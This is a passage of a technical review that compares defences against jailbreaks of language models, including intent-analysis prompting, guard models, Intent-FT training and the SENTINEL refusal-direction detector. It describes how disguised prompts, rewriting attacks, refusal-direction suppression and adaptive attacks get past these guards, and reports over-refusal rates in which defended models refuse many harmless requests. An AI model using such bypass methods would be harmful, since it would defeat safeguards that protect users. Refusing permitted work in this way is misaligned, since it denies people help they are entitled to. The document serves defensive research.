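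The two-call version still stops nearly all gibberish attacks and simple rewrites. It does worst on long disguises and mixed requests, although Intention Analysis is designed to find harmful questions inside other text.

Chen and colleagues say this is because the model has to read the manipulative text to analyse it. If that text contains instructions strong enough to override the developer's, they can also override the request to state the intent. In one failure with the two-call version, the model described the intention correctly but went on to write the harmful content in the same reply, and refused only in the second call. A developer could prevent that leak by hiding the first reply from the user, but the one-call version has no separate reply to hide.

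Chen and colleagues tested Intention Analysis as a rival to their own defence, SENTINEL, and they give no results for these two models without a defence. Their closest comparison is the older Llama-3-8B, which gave harmful answers to 3.7% of the AutoDAN prompts with no defence, compared with 9.3% for Llama-3.1-8B with Intention Analysis. The newer model may be more vulnerable to these prompts, or Intention Analysis may do little against them.

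Another re-test, on the 2026 model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found better protection but much more over-refusal. In *SRD-GUARD*, Wang, Wan and Wang (2026) report that Intention Analysis stopped between 97.5% and 99.5% of attacks, depending on the method, compared with about 48% to 85% without a defence. But the model also refused 38% of harmless, sensitive-sounding requests, up from 10%. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) describes the same pattern and attributes it to prompting the model twice with safety reminders. If that is right, the reminders cause much of the over-refusal and some of the protection.

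### Rewriting borderline requests

*IntentionReasoner* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds rewriting as a third option besides allowing or blocking a request. A separate guard model reads the prompt, reasons about its harmless and harmful readings, and assigns one of four labels: completely harmless, borderline harmless, borderline harmful or completely harmful. The guard refuses completely harmful requests. It rewrites borderline harmful ones to remove the risky part, and the main model answers the new version. It can also rewrite harmless requests to make them clearer.

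Shen and colleagues trained guard models of three sizes on about 163,000 queries, for which DeepSeek-V3 had written reasoning, labels and rewrites. They then used reinforcement learning. The guard wrote several outputs for each query, and training made the outputs that scored above the group's average more likely. The score combined the format, the label, the safety and usefulness of the rewrite, and its length. For a borderline harmful request, usefulness was

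R_u = 0.5 × R_q(x, y′) + 0.5 × R_q(x′, y′)

Here x is the original request, x′ is the rewrite, y′ is the answer to the rewrite, and R_q is another model's rating of how good an answer is for a given request. The term with x discourages rewrites that drift from the original request. The term with x′ rewards a good answer to the safer rewrite, even if it leaves part of the original request unanswered.

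The table compares IntentionReasoner with two other guard models on six collections of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Guard model | F1 | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 0.742 | 5.6% | 20.4% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 0.779 | 6.6% | 18.4% |
| IntentionReasoner 1.5B | 0.970 | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| IntentionReasoner 7B | 0.994 | 1.2% | 0.0% |

An F1 of 0.994 is implausibly high for a task on which careful human annotators often disagree, and the scoring rules explain much of it. If WildGuard flags a harmless request, that counts as over-refusal, but IntentionReasoner can label the same request borderline harmful and rewrite it without penalty, even if the user no longer gets what they asked for. A harmful request counts as stopped if the rewrite is safe. A guard that labelled every request borderline harmful and rewrote it as something harmless would therefore get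 a perfect score.

WildGuard supplied the safety reward during training and also judged whether the rewrites were safe in the tests, so IntentionReasoner had already learned to produce rewrites that WildGuard would rate as safe. Four of the six test collections come from the same sources as the training data, which probably raised its scores too.

The jailbreak tests are better evidence, because a different guard model judged the main model's answers. Shen and colleagues used 50 harmful requests and five attack methods. With Qwen2.5-7B as the main model, average attack success fell from 74.4% without a guard to 5.6% with WildGuard and 0.4% with the largest IntentionReasoner. The test was small, and 0.4% is one successful prompt out of 250. Most of the advantage over WildGuard comes from one attack method, which succeeded 11 times out of 50 against WildGuard and once against the largest IntentionReasoner.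 The same method succeeded 12 times against the middle-sized IntentionReasoner, so the advantage may not be very robust.

Rewriting a request could be especially useful when a guardrail can't verify a user's claim. If someone claims to be a teacher locked out of her laptop, the guardrail could rewrite the request to ask how a teacher can regain access through the school's IT office. That would give a real teacher most of what she needs and a lying student very little. The guardrail still has to flag the request as borderline, though, and a convincing story may prevent that.

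### Comparing a request with plainer versions of itself

SRD-GUARD, which Wang, Wan and Wang released in September 2026, also rewrites requests, but mainly to see how dangerous they look without their context. A language model writes five plainer versions that should keep the user's actual goal and drop unnecessary role-play, scenarios or justifications. Four small models then rate the original and each rewrite from 0 (harmless) to 10 (dangerous), and the system averages the four ratings. If S₀ is the average for the original and S₁ to S₅ are the averages for the rewrites, the rules are:

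- If any of the six scores is 6 or more, block the request.
- If all six are below 3, pass the original on unchanged.
- Otherwise, calculate Δ = (S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₄ + S₅)/5 − S₀. If Δ is positive, pass on the highest-scoring rewrite with a safety warning. If not, pass on the original with a warning.

Suppose the student's school play scores 3.5 and the rewrites score 4.0, 4.5, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.5. The rewrites average 4.8, so Δ is 1.3, and the main model receives the most dangerous-looking rewrite, which scored 5.5. Wang, Wan and Wang report that the main model is more likely to recognise and refuse a harmful request in that form. This relies on the main model having its own safety training.

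The tests of SRD-GUARD covered three attack methods and 300 harmless requests that look risky. One of the main models was a version of Llama-3-8B without the usual safety restrictions.

| Defence | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attacks stopped | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, over-refusal | Uncensored Llama-3-8B, attacks stopped | Uncensored Llama-3-8B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention Analysis | 98.7% | 38.3% | 84.6% | 45.7% |
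| SRD-GUARD | 100% | 12.0% | 91.4% | 8.0% |
| SRD-GUARD without rewrites | 64.5% | 16.5% | 50.7% | 8.5% |
| SRD-GUARD with one rating model | 96.3% | 50.0% | 90.3% | 37.0% |

Without the rewrites, the share of attacks stopped falls by more than a third on both models, while over-refusal rises only slightly. This comparison removes only one component, so it is stronger causal evidence than Zhang and colleagues had for the intent step. Averaging several ratings mainly reduces over-refusal, because the single rating model tended to rate too many requests as dangerous.

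SRD-GUARD's performance seems sensitive to its exact settings. When Wang, Wan and Wang added a fifth rating model, the share of attacks stopped in one test fell from 85% to 66% and over-refusal rose from 8% to 32%. Including one more rating in an average shouldn't normally worsen the results that much, so the thresholds may suit the original four models and not others. They also compared different numbers of rewrites and rating models on an attack included in the main results, which could make the chosen settings look better than they would on new attacks. SRD-GUARD also takes a lot of computation, because each request needs 24 ratings on top of the rewriting. As with IntentionReasoner, the tests were fixed.

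A rise in the score after rewriting shows that the context made the request look safer, but not that the context was false. Without the locked-out teacher's explanation, her request to get into a locked laptop looks more dangerous whether or not she is telling the truth. Wang, Wan and Wang acknowledge that a research purpose or a defensive motive can be genuine or a disguise, and that the wording doesn't clearly show which. They instruct the rewriting model to keep context that is essential to the request, but the model can't check whether that context is true.

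## Training guard models on intent labels

Intention Analysis relies only on a model's existing ability to infer intent. Training can improve that ability, but it requires examples labeled with intent. Whoever writes those labels also defines "intent" for the guardrail.

### Training the model that answers

*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* describes Intent-FT, which trains the chat model itself instead of adding a separate guard. The training set uses only 100 disguised prompts, taken from a public collection, along with the plain harmful request behind each one. A larger model read both versions and wrote out how the disguised prompt leads to the plain request, then added a refusal. In the school play example, the larger model would see both the play and the plain question about the laptop, while the chat model would see only the play and have to learn to find the question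 in it.

Another 500 examples are harmless prompts, each with a short statement of intent and an ordinary answer. They preserve the model's usefulness and teach it to state an intent for every request, not only suspicious ones. Training then minimises

L(θ) = −Σᵢ [log p_θ(intentᵢ | s, qᵢ) + log p_θ(answerᵢ | s, qᵢ, intentᵢ)]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, s for the developer's standing instructions and qᵢ for the prompt in example i. The loss falls as the model gives higher probability to the written intent, and to the written answer given that intent. In use, the software adds the marker that opens a statement of intent, so every reply starts with such a statement.

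The researchers tested Intent-FT on 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 10. Only a 10 counted as a successful attack. Each cell below gives the attack success rates with no defence, with Intention Analysis and with Intent-FT, in that order.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting by another model | 88 / 32 / 19% | 99 / 89 / 22% | 98 / 60 / 40% |
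| Fixed fictional scenario | 49 / 0 / 0% | 63 / 0 / 6% | 86 / 0 / 0% |
| Automated search for added text | 90 / 17 / 7% | 99 / 92 / 49% | 63 / 48 / 0% |
| Answer already begun for the model | 41 / 10 / 3% | 56 / 36 / 3% | not tested |
| Retraining on harmful examples | 71 / 62 / 0% | 70 / 54 / 0% | not tested |

The rewriting and search attacks adjust to the defended model, unlike the prompts in a fixed test. Intent-FT resists both much better than Intention Analysis does, though rewriting still succeeds against it for between a fifth and two fifths of the requests. With OpenAI's moderation classifier or Meta's Llama Guard 3 as a separate filter in front of an ordinary Llama, rewriting succeeds more than half the time.

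Some of these figures seem to overstate the protection. On GPT-4.1-mini, the average harm score under rewriting was 6.5, with 40 requests at 10, so the other 60 averaged about 4. A plain refusal would presumably score 1, so some of the attacks counted as failures still got something harmful. The search attack is normally guided by how the model's answer begins. Intent-FT answers always begin with an intent, so the researchers had the search look for refusal phrases instead. That is probably a cruder guide, and a weaker attack would explain part of the drop.

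The zeros for retraining also need caution. In that test, an attacker trains the model on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, but the defender adds ten safe examples to the training data. For Intent-FT, these examples include stated intents. A company can add such examples when customers retrain a model through its own service, but not when they have downloaded the model.

### What the intents contribute to Intent-FT

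After ordinary safety training on plain harmful requests paired with refusals, 98% of the rewriting attacks succeeded against Llama. That training lacked both disguised prompts and intents, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of intents. The experiment that comes closest to isolating it used 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful ones to train a version of Llama that had no prior chat training. Adding intents to the training made the model much more resistant to rewriting attacks and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

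Another experiment varied the number of disguised prompts from 0 to 100 and kept the 500 harmless examples. With no disguised prompts, the model learned to state intents but still gave harmful answers at a high rate. The rate fell steadily as the researchers added disguised prompts, and 60 were enough for good protection. So stating the intent does little on its own, and the model needs examples in which the apparent intent differs from the real one.

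The stated intents are also informative. The researchers took rewritten prompts that had defeated the ordinary models and added the intents that Intent-FT models wrote for them. This stopped nearly all of the attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and many of those on Llama, but helped Qwen much less. Qwen had weaker safety training, and stating the intent does little for a model that would answer the request even if it were undisguised.

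With Intent-FT, Llama and GPT-4.1-mini refused fewer harmless XSTest questions than they did with no defence. No other defence in the comparison achieved this on both models. In one example, a model trained with Intent-FT correctly understood a question about how to "smash" an exam as being about doing well, while a model using another defence took it to be about cheating. The researchers attribute the reduction in refusals to the absence of explicit safety reminders, but this is doubtful because their standing instruction for Intent-FT tells the model to follow safety and ethical guidelines. The harmless training examples seem a more likely cause.

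Scores on most tests of general ability changed little. Llama lost 4.8 points on a set of school science questions and 2.2 on arithmetic problems, while Qwen matched or improved on its original scores.

### When the attacker has the model's weights

Anyone who downloads a model can alter its internal signals while it runs. In ordinary chat models, harmful and harmless prompts produce different average signals. Researchers call this difference the refusal direction, and much of it reflects whether the model is about to refuse. Suppressing this direction makes many models comply with harmful requests.

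Intent-FT weakens this attack. Because each reply opens with an intent, the model no longer prepares a refusal as its first words, and the direction an attacker can extract is smaller. Harmful and harmless prompts still produce distinguishable signals, but the difference seems to spread over several directions. A mild intervention that worked well on ordinary models mostly failed on Intent-FT models, but a stronger one still succeeded in a significant share of cases.

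The researchers then tested whether the stronger intervention damages the model, using 300 multiple-choice questions per subject as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The table gives each model's accuracy before and after the attack needed for that model.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 → 74.3% | 51.7 → 53.7% | 56.7 → 57.7% |
| Intent-FT Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3 → 60.7% | 51.7 → 45.3% | 47.0 → 41.3% |
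| Ordinary Qwen-2.5-7B | 72.7 → 73.0% | 53.3 → 52.3% | 52.3 → 51.3% |
| Intent-FT Qwen-2.5-7B | 69.7 → 66.7% | 50.0 → 48.3% | 50.3 → 43.3% |

With 300 questions, each figure has a standard error of almost three points, so only the larger drops are meaningful. An attacker who breaks the Intent-FT Llama gets a somewhat less knowledgeable model, an effect the researchers call limited. Llama also scored almost ten points lower in chemistry before any attack, so the training itself may have reduced its knowledge.

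### Teaching a separate guard to write the intent

Intent-FT learns from intents that another model wrote. Ferrao and colleagues trained separate guard models on the AIMS descriptions, which people wrote. The AIMS dataset is less than a hundredth the size of the one Shen and colleagues used for IntentionReasoner.

The simplest version is supervised training. The guard reads a prompt and learns to reproduce the student's description of its intent, followed by "harmful" or "safe". To test what the description adds, Ferrao and colleagues trained a second Llama-3.1-8B on the labels alone. On two validation sets, also used to choose settings, the guard that wrote intents had an average F1 of 0.750, and the label-only guard had 0.668. A Llama without this training, prompted to reason step by step before giving a label, scored 0.687.

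This is the largest effect of intent descriptions in the study, but Ferrao and colleagues give no results for the label-only guard on the five benchmarks in their final comparison.

Ferrao and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a small model learns from explanations that a larger one writes. The larger model is given the correct label and has to justify it. In one condition it writes no intent, in another it infers the intent, and in a third it receives the human description. They ran all three conditions for twelve pairs of larger and smaller models, and in nine pairs one of the intent conditions did best. This is weak evidence that intents help, because two of the three conditions include an intent, and one of those two would do best in about eight of the twelve pairs even if intents made no difference.

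A narrower comparison, which held the best pair of models and the human labels fixed, is better evidence. In that comparison, adding the human intents raised average F1 from 0.811 to 0.822.

### Learning from wrong intents

Supervised training gives a guard only examples of outputs to produce, with none to avoid, so Ferrao and colleagues then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred output, c⁺, is the intent and label given by a human, and the rejected output, c⁻, is generated by the guard itself.

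To produce it, they sampled ten intents for each prompt from the supervised guard and discarded the labels that came with them. They then took the guard's most likely label given each intent. For the school play, the guard might write "get help with a school play" and then choose "safe".

The loss for each pair is

L = −log σ(β [log (p_θ(c⁺ | x) / p_ref(c⁺ | x)) − log (p_θ(c⁻ | x) / p_ref(c⁻ | x))])

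The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, x is the prompt, and p_ref is a frozen copy of the supervised guard. Training lowers the loss by raising the ratio of the preferred output's probability to the rejected output's, compared with the same ratio under the frozen copy. The constant β, set to 0.3, controls how strongly the loss responds to that change.

Ferrao and colleagues built two main versions. Label-error DPO rejects intents that lead to the wrong label. Intent-faithfulness DPO rejects intents that lead to the right label for the wrong reason, such as "insult a teacher in a play", which might also be labeled "harmful". In this second version, the Gemma judge model decided whether an intent misrepresented the user's goal.

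Each published score comes from the run with the highest validation score out of ten. The scores are 0.812 for label errors and 0.809 for faithfulness, up from 0.792 for the supervised guard. The ten label-error runs averaged 0.795 on the benchmarks, and the ten faithfulness runs averaged 0.786, which is below the starting point. A developer who ran the procedure once should expect almost no improvement.

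Picking the best run on validation data is normal, but here that data comes from ToxicChat and AEGIS 2.0, which also supply two of the five benchmarks. The last column below therefore gives the simple average of the scores on the other three.

| Guard or model | F1, five benchmarks | F1 without ToxicChat and AEGIS 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no training on AIMS | 0.749 | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.4, no training on AIMS | 0.815 | 0.864 |
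| Nemotron Safety 4B, best existing guard | 0.809 | 0.817 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 0.792 | 0.831 |
| Gemma-3-12B, supervised | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, label-error DPO, selected run | 0.812 | 0.835 |
| Gemma-3-12B, distillation with human intents | 0.822 | 0.868 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning, label reward | 0.818 | 0.858 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning, label and intent reward | 0.836 | 0.877 |

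Without the two related benchmarks, label-error DPO is only 0.004 ahead of supervised training. Most of its gain is on data resembling what Ferrao and colleagues used to select it. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a much larger model from OpenAI, becomes the best existing guard, averaging 0.865 on the three remaining benchmarks, well ahead of Nemotron.

### Rewarding the right intent

The strongest results come from reinforcement learning, which works here much as it does for IntentionReasoner. Ferrao and colleagues started from the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B and had it write 16 outputs for each prompt, each with some reasoning, an intent and a label. The reward for each output is a product:

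R = R_format × R_label × R_len × R_intent

- **R_format** is 1 for a correctly structured output, 0.5 or 0.1 if the guard adds stray text at the end, and 0 if software can't read the output.
- **R_label** is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the wrong one.
- **R_len** is 1 if the intent is between half and one and a half times as long as the human description, and 0.5 otherwise.
- **R_intent** is 1, 0.5 or 0.1, depending on how well the judge thinks the intent matches the human description.

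Multiplying means a good intent can't make up for a wrong label. Suppose the guard reads the school play and writes four outputs, all with the correct format and length. The judge's verdicts are invented for illustration.

| Intent and label | Label reward only | Full reward |
|---|---|---|
| Write a school play, safe | 0 | 0 |
| Insult a teacher, harmful | 1 | 0.1 |
| Get into a teacher's laptop, harmful | 1 | 0.5 |
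| See tomorrow's exam paper in advance, harmful | 1 | 1 |

Unlike the label reward, the full reward favors the last output over the second. The hope is that a guard that gets the reason right will also judge other prompts correctly.

The guard trained with the label reward had an average F1 of 0.818, compared with 0.836 for the guard trained with the full reward and 0.815 for GPT-5.4. Both trained guards generate an intent before the label, so the difference between their scores measures the value of rewarding a faithful intent. The experiment had no version without intents, so the results don't measure how much stating them helped.

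The 95% confidence intervals, 0.807 to 0.830 and 0.824 to 0.847, overlap slightly and reflect only the choice of test prompts. Scores also vary randomly between training runs, and Ferrao and colleagues report only one result for each reward. The scores of label-error DPO runs had a standard deviation of 0.010. If reinforcement learning varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.014, and a gap of 0.018 could easily be chance. Training with the full reward but starting from the supervised guard gave a score of 0.826, and another reinforcement learning algorithm reached 0.824 at most.

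Still, the full reward's advantage is about as large on the other three benchmarks, so it doesn't come from the selection data. Much of it comes from XSTest, where F1 rose from 0.904 to 0.958. On WildGuardTest, which includes many disguised prompts, F1 fell from 0.871 to 0.863. The intent reward seems to have helped more with harmless requests that look dangerous than with harmful ones that look innocent, although the purpose of collecting intents was to find hidden goals.

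In a large batch on a single GPU, the supervised guard took 4.7 milliseconds per prompt, and the best reinforcement learning guard, which also writes out its reasoning, took 25.3. A single prompt run alone would take longer, because the GPU processes batched prompts in parallel.

### Which mistakes remain

Ferrao and colleagues checked whether either DPO version or the full-reward guard got right each prompt that the supervised Llama guard got wrong in three prompt sets.

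| Set | Errors | Main kind of error | Errors that no other guard corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS validation prompts | 61 | 64% harmful but labelled safe | 34% |
| WildGuardTest | 205 | 69% harmful but labelled safe | 31% |
| ToxicChat | 252 | 52% harmless but labelled harmful | 27% |

On AIMS and WildGuardTest, which contain many disguised prompts, the guard mostly misses harm. The intent it states often repeats the cover story, including words like "fictional", "educational" or "researcher" but leaving out the harmful content. The guard had trained on a few hundred human descriptions of intent that leave out the cover story, but these apparently didn't teach it to recognize disguised intent in general.

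On ToxicChat, a guard's label didn't always follow from the intent it stated. For a prompt asking a model to impersonate a data scientist, the supervised guard described the request accurately but wrongly called it harmful. The reinforcement learning guard wrote the same intent and called it safe. Reinforcement learning corrected 71 wrongly flagged prompts, and for six of them both guards wrote closely similar intents.

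DPO corrected more of the cover-story errors, and reinforcement learning corrected more of the false alarms, so no single guard would fix 70% of the errors. The last column of the table is optimistic because it counts an error as corrected if any of three guards got the prompt right, and because it leaves out prompts that the supervised guard got right and the others got wrong.

Some of the uncorrected prompts have contested labels. The 21 uncorrected errors are about 12% of the roughly 170 prompts in the AIMS validation set, close to the share of single-annotator labels that may be wrong. Other errors are clear failures of the method. In one prompt, a user who claims to be a civil engineer asks how to bring down a large old structure in what they say is a simulation. The annotator marked the prompt harmful, but all the guards described it as a request for a demolition guide and labeled it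 safe.

Ferrao and colleagues acknowledge that that description isn't obviously wrong. As with the locked-out teacher, the user's claim might be true, and more training on intents may not help a guard check it.

### Intent as one of three labels

*DT-Guard*, from the Chinese company Ant Group, works on a much larger scale and uses a simpler notion of intent. The guard outputs an intent, then a risk category, then a verdict of safe, unsafe or borderline. This order is meant to make the verdict depend on the first two outputs. The model GLM-5.1 wrote these labels and its reasoning for examples in existing safety datasets. Where its verdict contradicted the original label, it labeled the example three more times. If all three verdicts agreed, experts checked the change. Otherwise, the example was labeled "borderline".

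The intent label has three values: "normal" for benign requests and safe answers, "risky" for unsafe content without a jailbreak technique, and "attack" for unsafe prompts that use one. None of them describes what the user wants to achieve. The final dataset has 471,612 normal examples and 450,000 safe ones. The totals are consistent with safe examples being labeled normal and unsafe ones risky or attack, with only the borderline ones varying. If so, the intent label mostly repeats the safety verdict, and the student who poses as a locked-out teacher would probably be labeled normal.

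After an initial round of training, DT-Guard labels each training example three times, and the number of correct verdicts decides what happens next:

- With three correct verdicts, the example needs no further training.
- With none, the guard gets more supervised training on it, with the reasoning written out. DPO wouldn't work well here because the guard has produced no correct output to prefer.
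- With one or two, the correct and incorrect outputs become the preferred and rejected sides of DPO pairs.

The guard doesn't write out its reasoning in use. Training it with reasoning for every example lowered average F1 across prompts and answers from 0.856 to 0.828, and the team suspects that the guard came to rely on reasoning it could no longer write. Keeping the reasoning only for borderline examples and half of the rest brought the average to 0.860.

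The finished guard averaged 0.886 on ten sets of prompts, compared with 0.852 for Qwen3Guard-8B, a guard twice its size. Intent labels account for little of that lead. The same base model scored 0.855 without intent labels or reasoning, and adding intent labels raised this to 0.863. On seven sets of answers, they raised the score from 0.847 to 0.848. DPO on the hard cases produced the largest single gain, raising the score on prompts from 0.865 to 0.886.

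More than half of the gain from intent labels comes from one benchmark, HarmBench, where F1 rose from 0.947 to 0.995. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, so a guard can improve there just by flagging more. On the WildGuard prompts, where many requests are disguised and intent ought to matter most, F1 was 0.870 both with and without intent labels. The finished guard scored 0.888 on them, slightly below Qwen3Guard-8B at 0.891.

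The training data may explain some of this. Only 10,972 of the 811,897 examples carry the attack label, which is 1.35% of all examples and about 2.4% of the prompts. Guard models tend to lose accuracy on kinds of prompts that weren't in their training data, and DT-Guard's contains few disguised ones. Intent-FT needed only 60 to 100 disguised prompts, but each came with an explanation of what the disguise concealed. In DT-Guard's data, the intent label for such a prompt is just the word "attack".

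## Finding intent in the model's internal signals

When trained guards write out a user's intent, they often repeat the user's cover story. Another kind of guardrail examines the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt, instead of a written statement of intent. The premise is that these numbers may represent a harmful goal even when the prompt's wording hides it.

### The refusal direction

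A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state or activation. A typical model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

The refusal direction r is the average hidden state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones, taken at one layer and token position and scaled to length 1. A new prompt's score is the projection of its hidden state h onto r, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results.

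Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, with averages of (1, 2) for harmless prompts and (4, 6) for harmful ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). The harmless average scores 2.2 and the harmful average scores 7.2. A new prompt with hidden state (3, 5) scores 5.8, which is closer to the harmful average.

A high score may only mean that the model is about to refuse, not that it represents the request as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states at the last token of a request and at the end of the markers that chat software adds after it. At the last token of the request, the states for harmful requests mostly resembled one another, even when the model went on to answer. At the end of the markers, the states for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for harmless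 requests. Removing the markers lowered Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on plainly harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

Zhao and colleagues also altered the hidden states. They gave models harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights", and asked whether these could cause harm. Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction tended to produce "yes", while pushing them along the refusal direction still produced "no". They found that certain jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave most of the harmfulness signal in place. This supports the premise for those jailbreaks, but it also means a refusal score can miss the attacks that work.

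### How SENTINEL extracts a request

Chen and colleagues' defence, SENTINEL, uses the refusal direction but first tries to remove the disguise. It relies on the fact that a useful answer has to be about what the user wants. If a user hides a question about getting into a teacher's laptop inside a school play, the part of the answer that explains how to do it matches the hidden question and has little in common with the stage directions.

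After every ten tokens of the answer, up to ten times, SENTINEL does the following:

1. It cuts the prompt and the unfinished answer into overlapping windows of 5, 10 and 15 tokens. It averages the final-layer hidden states in each window and scales the result to length 1.
2. It gives each window a weight, favouring parts of the prompt and answer that match.
3. It scores each token by averaging the weights of the windows that contain it.
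4. It makes five shortened versions of the combined text, each keeping only tokens that score above a different threshold, and selects two dissimilar versions.
5. It runs both through the model and averages their projections onto the refusal direction. If the average is too high, it stops the answer and adds a refusal.

The cutoff is two standard deviations above the average score of a set of harmless prompts. About 97.5% of harmless prompts should fall below it if their scores follow a bell curve.

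The weights in the second step come from minimising

pᵀD_xy q − α(pᵀD_xx p + qᵀD_yy q)

Here p holds the weights of the prompt windows and q those of the answer windows, and each set adds up to 1. D_xy contains the squared distances between prompt and answer windows, while D_xx and D_yy contain the distances within the prompt and within the answer. The first term is small when the selected parts of the prompt and answer have similar hidden states. The second term rewards variety among the selected windows, so the selection doesn't shrink to a single matching phrase.

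The variety term is weaker than it looks. If m_x and m_y are the weighted averages of the selected windows and V_x and V_y are their variances, the same objective can be written as

‖m_x − m_y‖² + (1 − 2α)(V_x + V_y)

Chen and colleagues set α to 0.25, which halves the penalty on variety but doesn't remove it. If a prompt window and an answer window had identical hidden states, putting all the weight on that pair would give the lowest possible value, zero. In practice, SENTINEL starts with equal weights and takes only five optimisation steps, which is probably much of the reason the selection stays broad.

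### A harmless example

Suppose a student hides "How do I smash tomorrow's chemistry exam?" in a school play, and the model starts to answer with revision advice. This example uses only three prompt windows ("a castle at dusk", "how do I smash" and "tomorrow's chemistry exam") and two answer windows ("to do well" and "the chemistry topics") to keep the arithmetic short.

The invented squared distances are 0.3 between matching prompt and answer windows and 0.5 between the other pairs from the question and answer. The two question windows are 0.8 apart, as are the two answer windows, and the castle is 1.5 from everything. With equal weights on the selected windows, the objective is:

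| Selected windows | First term | Variety | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matching pair | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Both question windows, both answer windows | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| All prompt windows, both answer windows | 0.77 | 1.24 | 0.46 |

One shortened text might keep most of the play, and another might keep only "smash chemistry exam do well topics". The second selection has the lowest value, so the words of the question score highly and the castle scores close to zero.

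The selection rule first picks the version whose tokens have the highest total score, which is always the least filtered one because filtering can only remove tokens. The rule then adds the version least similar to the first. Suppose the two score 2.4 and 3.6 on the refusal direction, with the second higher because "smash" has lost some of its context. If harmless prompts average 2.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8, the cutoff is 3.8. The two versions average 3.0, which is below the cutoff, so the student gets the revision advice.

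### Results on known attacks

Chen and colleagues tested SENTINEL on four small models from 2023 and 2024, using 300 harmful requests from HarmBench for each of seven kinds of attack. The attacks included added gibberish, long disguises, rewriting, harmful requests mixed with harmless ones, and requests split into fragments. The table shows the average attack success rate across all seven, and how often the models refused ordinary questions and harmless questions that sound risky. Each cell gives the figure without SENTINEL, then with it.

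| Model | Attack success | Ordinary questions refused | Risky-sounding questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.4 → 2.4% | 0.9 → 3.1% | 15.8 → 34.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18.4 → 1.9% | 0.8 → 3.1% | 7.4 → 29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.5 → 2.9% | 0.5 → 1.6% | 1.7 → 24.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 54.4 → 4.4% | 0.5 → 2.1% | 5.3 → 20.8% |

The protection is strong and fairly even across the attacks. On the newer models used in the comparison with Intention Analysis, long disguises succeeded less than 1% of the time and mixed requests 6% to 9% of the time.

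SENTINEL's over-refusal, which Chen and colleagues describe as low, is low only compared with some other defences. On Llama-3-8B, Circuit Breaker, which retrains the model to disrupt harmful answers, stopped about as many attacks as SENTINEL but refused 49.0% of the harmless questions that sound risky. On Llama-2-7B, however, a defence that adds protective text to each prompt refused only 23.5% of them and let 4.2% of attacks through. With SENTINEL, Mistral refuses about one in four of these questions, compared with one in 58 without it.

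SENTINEL also adds delay. On a high-end GPU, each check took about 0.17 seconds for short prompts and 0.43 seconds for the longest disguised prompts. A harmless answer of 100 tokens or more goes through all ten checks, which would add roughly 2 to 4 seconds in total.

### What the extraction contributes

To see whether the matching finds the hidden request, Chen and colleagues measured how often words from the original request scored higher than other words in the prompt, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Matching scored close to 1 for most attacks. When they assigned token scores at random, the value was about 0.5 and many more jailbreaks passed as harmless. Projecting the whole text without extraction also left many jailbreaks overlapping with harmless prompts on Llama-2-7B.

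These comparisons are good evidence that extraction helps, although they used attacks that were also in the main test. α, the number of thresholds and the number of shortened texts were chosen using two of those attacks on Vicuna, so the Vicuna results may be slightly inflated.

Extraction worked less well on one set of elaborate role-play prompts, where the ranking score was about 0.75 on Vicuna. Chen and colleagues explain that Vicuna tends to expand on the role instead of answering the request. SENTINEL still stopped most of these attacks because the roles were violent or criminal. In those cases it was detecting the role used as a disguise, so a harmless-looking role might not have triggered it.

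### Attacks designed against SENTINEL

Chen and colleagues also ran an adaptive test in which the attacker had full access to the model and knew how SENTINEL matches text. The attacker could adjust 20 vectors placed after the prompt. Because these vectors did not have to correspond to real words, the attacker had more freedom than a user typing a prompt. The attacker tried to make SENTINEL rank the words of the harmful request below the irrelevant ones while still getting the model to comply.

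In one version, the attacker demanded only that the answer begin in a cooperative tone. In the other, the answer also had to begin on the harmful topic. The table compares attack success rates on Vicuna-7B, the only model in this test.

| Starting attack | Not adapted | Adapted, cooperative opening | Adapted, opening on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish added to the request | 6.0% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
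| Long disguising text (AutoDAN) | 2.7% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Long disguising text (GPTFuzz) | 4.3% | 3.7% | 4.7% |

The first version broke the extraction. Ranking scores fell to between 0.14 and 0.32, well below chance, but the answers were often gibberish or off topic. Keeping the answer on topic pushed the ranking scores back up to about 0.95. This suggests that attackers will struggle to break the extraction and still get a useful answer, because a useful answer usually has to mention the harmful subject.

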